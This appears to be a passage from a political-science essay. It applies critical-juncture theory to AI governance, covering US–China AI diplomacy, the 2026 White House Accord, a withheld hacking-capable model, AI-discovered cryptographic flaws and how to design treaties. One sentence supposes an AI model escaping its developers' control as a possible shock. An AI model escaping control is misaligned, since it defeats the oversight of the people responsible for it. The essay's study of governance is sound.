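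Capoccia accepts that gradual change is common, and that there is little reason to study an institution's founding in detail if groups continually remake it. But he objects that theories of gradual change make institutions look too easy to reshape. Nearly every political system has groups that lose out under existing institutions, so their presence cannot explain why some institutions change and others do not. The existing rules may determine which of these groups get a chance to change an institution.

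Incumbents who control the timetable can often outlast a demand for reform. In the mid-1990s the Dutch press took an unusual interest in shareholders' rights, and the government called for changes. Negotiations with the managers' associations lasted two years and ended in a compromise close to the managers' position. By then the press had lost interest, and lobbying stopped even the compromise from becoming law. Capoccia takes the case from Pepper Culpepper, who found a similar pattern in France. Governments there responded to scandals over executive pay by handing the problem to industry committees.

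This partly restores the case for Friedman's advice, because reformers with a finished bill can press for a vote before public attention fades. But a bill would have helped the Dutch reformers only if they could also have avoided the negotiations, because the managers' advantage came from controlling the procedure.

Founding ideas can also limit how far judges and officials reinterpret a rule. West Germany's 1949 constitution and later laws distinguished legitimate politics from activity that threatened the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". Because the rules on parties, associations, free speech and public employment all used this distinction, a judge who abandoned it in one field would have contradicted the rules in the others. Germans have argued fiercely over particular bans, but the distinction has survived. Capoccia concludes that reinterpretation is easier where related rules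 rest on inconsistent ideas.

A founding choice can even set limits its makers did not intend. Franklin Roosevelt had workers pay contributions towards Social Security partly to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. Decades later, the same arrangement helped protect the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it. The rule's purpose had changed, as theorists of gradual change would expect, but it still constrained politicians.

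### Telling the two accounts apart

Some of this dispute is about words. Britain's Labour Party set out to abolish the House of Lords, but governments instead cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life from 1958 and removed most hereditary members in 1999. Whether this was a transformation or an adjustment depends on whether the essence of the chamber was hereditary privilege or being an unelected house that revises laws. Researchers can avoid the problem by naming the feature they want to explain before they look at what happened to it.

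The Pan American case looks different depending on the feature:

| Feature | In 1890 | By 1923 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Washington | Washington |
| Main source of money | United States | United States |
| Subjects | Commercial information | Trade, health, law, science and treaties |
| Control | State Department | Board of all members, with a resolution for an elected chairman |

The founding conference decided where the organization would be based and who would pay for most of it, and later bargains changed neither. The organization's successor, the Organization of American States, still has its headquarters in Washington. The founding explains much less about the subjects the original organization dealt with and its governing board.

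Defenders of critical junctures would find it hard to argue that each conference was a small juncture, because Capoccia and Kelemen's definition requires choices in a juncture to matter more than those made afterwards. The decisions of 1896 did not close off those of 1902, and the members who lost in 1906 were able to try again. Capoccia and Kelemen acknowledge that layering, drift and conversion are alternatives to their model.

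Failed attempts to change a feature are useful evidence for testing any claim of lock-in. If groups are still contesting the feature, attempts to change it should continue, and some should succeed without an outside shock. A long quiet period is consistent with both lock-in and continued contest, because opponents may have given up or may be changing how officials apply the rule. Researchers therefore have to compare both the rule's wording and what officials did under it in different years.

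Counterfactuals can help too, because a change that people would soon have made anyway fits the gradual account better. Scholars disagree about whether the European Court's rulings of 1963 and 1964 were such a change, so they are hard to classify.

Capoccia thinks each account is valid in some circumstances, but that researchers still lack a good theory of which circumstances favour which. The cases suggest part of an answer. A founding choice is most likely to last when the rule is precise and the people who benefit must consent to any change. Piecemeal change is more likely when the wording is loose, members meet regularly and dissatisfied members have no better alternative. One sentence of the UN Charter contains both kinds of rule. For more than eighty years the permanent members have kept their power to block decisions, but the meaning of a "concurring" vote began to change within the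 first year.

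## What the theory says about an AI shock

An AI shock is a sudden event or discovery involving AI that is large enough to disturb existing political constraints. It might be an accident, an attack, or the news that a model can do something almost nobody expected. Critical juncture theory can help identify which institutions such a shock could change, who would choose among the options, and which parts of their choice would be hard to undo. It does not help predict when a shock will come.

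### Four institutions with separate constraints

People who expect a crisis to produce "AI governance" often have several institutions in mind. At least four could change, though not necessarily together.

| Institution | Who has to agree | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding between the United States and China | The two presidents | A dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and a principle on military AI |
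| United Nations body | Most members and, in practice, the major powers | A scientific panel and a discussion forum, neither with power to make rules |
| National law, taking the United States as the example | Congress and the president | State laws and draft federal bills, but no general federal law on the most advanced models |
| Oversight of companies | The companies and the officials who deal with them | A voluntary accord that promises audits |

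In late September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and four days later six American companies signed a safety accord with the White House. Neither event created an opening for change at the UN. In November, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The midterm elections that month improved the prospects for a federal AI law, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the elections gave no international body new powers.

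An accident at an American company could therefore lead Congress to pass a bill while a finished draft treaty goes unused, in which case the people who drafted the treaty would have prepared for the wrong institution.

### What could loosen each constraint

In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the think tank Chatham House, argued that several obstacles made binding global rules almost impossible. The United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it sees little reason to bind them by treaty, and China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models and training methods. International institutions lack technical skill and the power to enforce rules. Private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Governments and citizens also increasingly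 disagree about basic facts.

The rivalry would ease if both governments came to fear the same danger more than they feared each other. That could happen if an AI model escaped its developers' control, or if criminals used one to attack banks in both countries. A breakthrough by one side would more likely intensify the rivalry.

Weak institutions are a different problem, because a shock can bring money and legal powers within weeks, but training inspectors takes longer. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which could start with people who already knew each other. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in about a hundred countries within a day. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but Wilkinson and colleagues found that little changed internationally because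 no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

Companies are most likely to share what they know when they need something from a government, such as legal protection or help in warning everyone affected. An accident would increase the demand for disclosure, but the company would still hold most of the evidence. Wilkinson and colleagues report that in 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' investment for 2026 alone at $527 billion. A regulator with so much less money will often have to rely on a company's account of what happened.

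Disagreement about facts should matter least when the damage is visible and its cause is easy to establish. If an AI system shut down a power grid and engineers could show how, governments could agree on what had happened. But if they suspected that someone had used AI to help make a virus, they might argue for years about where it came from, as they did over Covid-19.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all major powers equally, has a clear cause, and falls in a field with respected experts and existing institutions. They derive this list largely from the response to the 2008 crisis, their main example of international success, and compare it with WannaCry and Covid-19. Three cases are too few to show which conditions are necessary. The 2008 crisis also fits the first condition less well than they suggest, because China's large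 banks came through mostly unharmed and the damage to China came from a collapse in its exports. Unequal harm is probably enough if it is large enough for each power to want an agreement.

### Shared harm and one-sided advantage

Two governments that both want an agreement may still not keep it. Suppose each is deciding whether to limit a risky kind of AI.

- H is the harm each suffers if a disaster happens.
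- p is the chance of a disaster if neither limits the technology, r the chance if only one does, and q the chance if both do.
- G is what a government gives up by limiting its own development.
- A is the extra advantage a government gains by carrying on while its rival stops.

Both prefer shared limits to none if:

(p − q) × H > G

Neither gains by cheating if:

(r − q) × H > G + A

As an invented example, suppose p is 10%, r is 6%, q is 2%, H is 100, G is 3 and A is 5. Shared limits reduce each government's expected harm by 8 and its benefits by 3, so both governments want them. But a government that cheats gains 8 and adds only 4 to its expected harm, so both are tempted to cheat. Now suppose an accident convinces both that the harm from a disaster would be 250. Cheating then adds 10 to a government's expected harm, more than the 8 it gains, so the agreement can hold. If the accident also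 shows that the technology is very useful in war, and A rises to 10, the gain from cheating rises to 13 and both are tempted again.

A shock that frightens everyone can fail to produce a stable agreement if it also makes the technology look more valuable, because governments then have more to gain from cheating. Inspection helps because a government has less to gain from cheating if it expects its rival to discover it quickly and respond.

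The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits this reasoning. Both sides had come close to a war that would have destroyed them, and within eight months they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August 1963 they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The American atomic monopoly of 1946, by contrast, gave one side an advantage it would not give up first.

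### Claude Mythos Preview

Three American events in 2026 show how these ideas apply to AI. They are at most candidates for critical junctures, because a critical juncture requires a lasting result and all three events are too recent to have had one.

In April Anthropic, an American AI company, withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organizations access so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

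Anthropic restricted access voluntarily. On 9 June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The episode showed that a company would hold back a product for a time, but a competitor with a similar model would still have been free to release it, so the restriction looks more like a precedent than a turning point. It might matter more if governments later copied the idea of letting defenders use a model first.

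### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary pledge. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it commits the companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president presented the accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

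The opportunity for new rules before the Accord came from a few weeks of public alarm rather than a disaster. Prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter rules, but officials and companies chose the mildest measures that could still count as a response. This resembles the Dutch dispute over shareholders' rights in the 1990s, in which long negotiations with managers outlasted the public's attention.

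The Accord could also become a foothold, as the weak Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did after 1964. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the Accord's promises could still become law. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. An audit gives outsiders information that companies used to keep private, which would loosen one of Chatham House's constraints. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one. It will be too early to judge the Accord until the standards exist and an auditor has found something that a company wanted to hide.

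### The cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the flaws are in the mathematics itself and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

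*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week before the announcement. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret communications, called for faster upgrades to encryption, and eight large technology companies supported it. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in one notice that day, but in another, issued with two other federal bodies, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both notices can be accurate, because a serious flaw may not be easy to exploit soon. But an official seeking support for new rules would have had trouble explaining the problem.

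The clearest change so far is that both companies moved up their own switch to newer encryption, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They could do this because the replacement already existed. NIST, the US standards agency, had begun looking in 2016 for encryption that future quantum computers could not break, and it published its first standards in 2024. Those standards became urgent because of a different threat.

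This is some of the best evidence for preparation in any of the AI cases, though luck also helped. The new standards were unaffected because they rely on different mathematics. On Monday of that week, Anthropic had reported a theoretical attack on quantum-era encryption standards, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. If it had been practical, some of the prepared replacements might have failed just when people needed them. Adopting encryption is also easier than adopting a treaty, because each company can start without a rival's consent.

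The effect on oversight is less clear. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the companies must act responsibly "as they committed" in the Accord, so officials were already using the pledge to set expectations ten weeks after the signing. However, the companies had reported the flaws though no law specifically for AI discoveries set out whom to tell and when. One case is not enough to establish an expectation, but if the companies do the same next time, the practice may become one that others find hard to ignore.

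The discovery also eased one constraint within the United States by moving some information from private companies to the government, but it may have tightened another by making cooperation between countries harder. Everyone who uses the affected cryptography is at risk, but for now only a few companies and officials know where the flaws are, and an intelligence agency could exploit those flaws as well as defend against them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that American officials had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The companies' statement does not mention China or the new channel for incidents, and its reminder that "American labs are not the only research labs" reads more like a warning to hurry than an offer to cooperate.

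### What Washington and Beijing agreed without a disaster

The agreement between the US and China to create a channel for reporting AI incidents came out of ordinary diplomacy. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that officials discussed trade and AI a few days before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Both governments' accounts of the visit, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely. Besides agreeing to create the channel, the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November.

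After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

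Many readers of Wilkinson and colleagues' description of deadlock would have expected less than this. But Wilkinson and colleagues allowed for limited cooperation in narrow areas, and the agreements fit that exception. Neither government gave up anything it was building. *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that both presidents rejected calls to slow AI development. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

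The channel may also be less ready than it sounds. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who will staff it or what happens after an alert. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. But their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal to test relations.

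At the UN, progress has been slower and has mostly concerned weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November, after thirteen years of discussion, to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. They gave experts two years and left open whether the rules would be binding. The General Assembly's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both created in 2025, can inform governments but not bind them.

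### Ready texts and existing institutions

Wilkinson and colleagues propose making "off-the-shelf" treaties usable in a crisis by fixing the main obligations and wording in advance, dividing the rest into parts that negotiators can combine as needed, and having existing bodies enforce the treaty. Governments would also agree beforehand on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, and crossing one would trigger a predetermined response.

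Their main example of a ready text is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. They credit an existing draft with speeding up the agreement, but the first proposals dated from 2009 and 2010, so adoption still took about six years. Two political changes did more to bring about the agreement. In 2013 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to work together on HFCs, and negotiators later gave India, the Gulf states and some others more time to comply. Governments also adopted the amendment at a scheduled meeting, not in a crisis, so it is a better example of patient negotiation than of a shock leading governments to adopt an existing draft.

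A text drafted in advance mainly raises readiness, one of the three probabilities that determine whether a government adopts a plan. For an agreement between Washington and Beijing, selection is the bigger obstacle. The most useful preparation may be to work out what each side could offer the other, and how each could check the other's compliance without seeing its confidential models.

Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend formal crisis powers for AI safety and security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Governments would decide in advance what triggers these powers, which might include demanding data from companies and temporarily restricting a system. In most countries, this proposal is more likely to be adopted than a treaty, because a government can give its own institute a mandate without a rival's agreement. An institute would also have trained staff when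 a crisis came, whereas a draft would still need people to carry it out. But many institutes depend on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to models, and China was not a founding member of their international network. Stronger institutes would therefore help more with national law and cooperation among allies than with the rivalry between the two leading powers.

Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Lawfare), expect existing institutions to matter more than newly written rules. They apply Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the Black Death to AI and predict that AI will magnify differences between countries, for four reasons. First, AI affects many sectors in different ways. Second, it develops faster than law, so existing rules determine the first response. Third, access is very unequal, since more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance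 is in the United States and China, and 2.2 billion people are still offline. Fourth, policymakers disagree about what AI is, with some governments preparing for catastrophic risks and others thinking mainly about jobs or economic growth. Nagar and Eaves expect countries to diverge most if AI advances fast and stays concentrated in a few of them.

They cite a 2024 study of deepfakes as an example of existing law deciding the response. In the study, an American platform removed fake images reported as copyright violations but left up those reported as privacy violations. US law already required platforms to act on copyright complaints, while China had adopted rules specifically on deepfakes in 2022. Congress narrowed the gap in 2025 by passing a law that requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

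The arrival of AI as a whole also fits Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture poorly. It has no clear end, touches nearly every institution and could last for decades. Some of the differences that Nagar and Eaves describe, such as wealth and internet access, might produce different outcomes even without a juncture, which would make them rival explanations. Their argument works better for a particular shock, such as a serious accident that leads one country to license AI companies and another to protect them from lawsuits.

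Chatham House's proposals and the Lawfare argument conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different institutions. The same accident could lead to very different national laws and still produce a short international agreement on reporting accidents. Nagar and Eaves also want governments to prepare, by keeping up with technical developments, collecting data on how people use AI, and planning for several futures. These measures help whoever is in power, whatever the crisis, while a detailed treaty helps only if the crisis resembles the one its drafters imagined.

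The channel between Washington and Beijing is an obvious place to start. Officials could agree now on what counts as an incident, who answers at night, what facts the first message must contain and how the other side should reply. None of this limits what either country may build, so it is relatively easy to accept. If emergency measures shape later institutions, as Braun found in the euro area, a first message that works might also influence a later treaty more than a long draft treaty would.

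### Which parts of a hurried agreement would last

Governments that wrote an AI agreement in a few weeks would probably get some things wrong. The mistakes most likely to last are those that benefit a country whose consent is needed to correct them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons since then, but the date has not changed. Amending the treaty requires the consent of every recognized nuclear power that belongs to it. An AI agreement that gave special rights to today's two leading countries could be equally hard to revise if a third caught up.

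Omissions can last as well. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 set up no inspection system. Governments spent years negotiating one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has none. A hurried AI agreement might leave out inspections because they were the hardest part to settle, and their supporters could then wait just as long to add them.

Numbers and technical definitions would go out of date fastest. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The European Commission can change this figure without asking the EU's legislature to rewrite the whole act. A treaty without such a procedure would soon be in trouble. Nagar and Eaves cite a finding by METR, an organization that tests AI models, that the length of software tasks AI can complete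 has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the growth over five years is:

2^(60/7) ≈ 380

If negotiators set a limit to suit the AI systems of the time and reviewed it five years later, the systems would by then be able to complete tasks about 380 times as long.

Review conferences are the most common remedy, but they are weak if any member can block a decision. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to review it, and both the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. A fixed date at least forces governments to discuss a treaty's problems, which the UN Charter's promise of a review conference never did.

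Amendment rules can do more. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on substances that damage the ozone layer, members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on substances the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without separate ratification. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main group of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 members agreed on a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They agreed to stricter limits partly because companies were developing substitutes. An easy procedure would have achieved much less if the chemicals had been irreplaceable, as some governments may think advanced AI is.

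The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its lists of chemicals in an annex, which members can change more easily than the main text. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to add this group of chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. That was quick for a treaty, though slow compared with the pace of AI development. It was also the first change to the lists since the convention came into force in 1997, so an easy procedure does not guarantee that members will use it.

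By contrast, governments adopted an amendment in 2012 to extend the Kyoto Protocol's limits on greenhouse gases to the end of 2020. It needed 144 ratifications and came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

An expiry date changes what happens when governments cannot agree. Without one, a country that likes the existing rules can keep them by refusing any change. With one, a country that dislikes the rules can end them by refusing to renew. Suppose two governments each have an 80% chance of wanting to renew an agreement every five years, independently of each other. The chance that both do is 64%, and the chance that the agreement survives three renewals is:

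0.64³ ≈ 0.26

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed one extension of up to five years. The two countries used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor in force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The countries without nuclear weapons used the decision to win promises on disarmament and a stronger review process, but they gave up the bargaining power that another expiry date would have given them.

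National emergency laws can become permanent too. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, with expiry dates on sixteen of its surveillance provisions. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent.

It therefore seems best to treat the parts of an AI agreement separately. A channel for reporting accidents should have no expiry date, since it takes little to maintain and both sides would miss it in the next crisis. Technical limits belong in an annex that members can change every year. Emergency restrictions that officials have had no time to test should expire unless governments renew them. But Washington and Beijing could each insist on a veto over changes to the annex, and changing it would then be little faster than amending the agreement itself.

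### The case for gradual change

AI rules may instead accumulate without any single shock. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 after three years of negotiation. In September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York followed in December with a similar law. The White House Accord then added promises of audits. This looks like layering, and later drafters can copy each new rule.

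The agreements between Washington and Beijing follow the same pattern. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi applied a similar principle to all major military operations. The principle is vague enough for officials to expand or weaken it later. For example, a human who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision, at least formally. Soldiers and lawyers will decide in practice what "involved" means, possibly without any president having to sign a new text.

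Gradual change also suits a technology whose dangers are hard to foresee. Legislators can learn from one rule before they write the next, and a mistake in a state law does less damage than one in a treaty. Reformers who lose can try again in another state or at the next summit, as Latin American governments did in the Pan American Union.

But the steps so far have been those that burden governments and companies least. Companies can report incidents, publish frameworks and hire auditors while still building more capable systems. The gradual account does not explain why the United States and China would go on to limit development, which would require each to give up a possible advantage. Governments can also reverse earlier steps. In December 2025, Trump signed an order intended to stop states from regulating AI on their own. And if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing at the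 rate METR measured, it will increase about 35-fold while a legislature spends three years passing a law.

The gradual account fits the record on company oversight and national law to the end of 2026 better than the idea of one decisive crisis does. A shock that frightens both the United States and China still seems the more likely route to limits that bind both, unless it also convinces them that the technology is worth more. The Accord doesn't fit either account well, because it was a small step that followed a few weeks of alarm. If officials tighten the standards due in January 2027 year after year without another scare, that would support the gradual account. If the standards stay the same until the next serious incident and then change within weeks, that would support the view of Friedman's followers.
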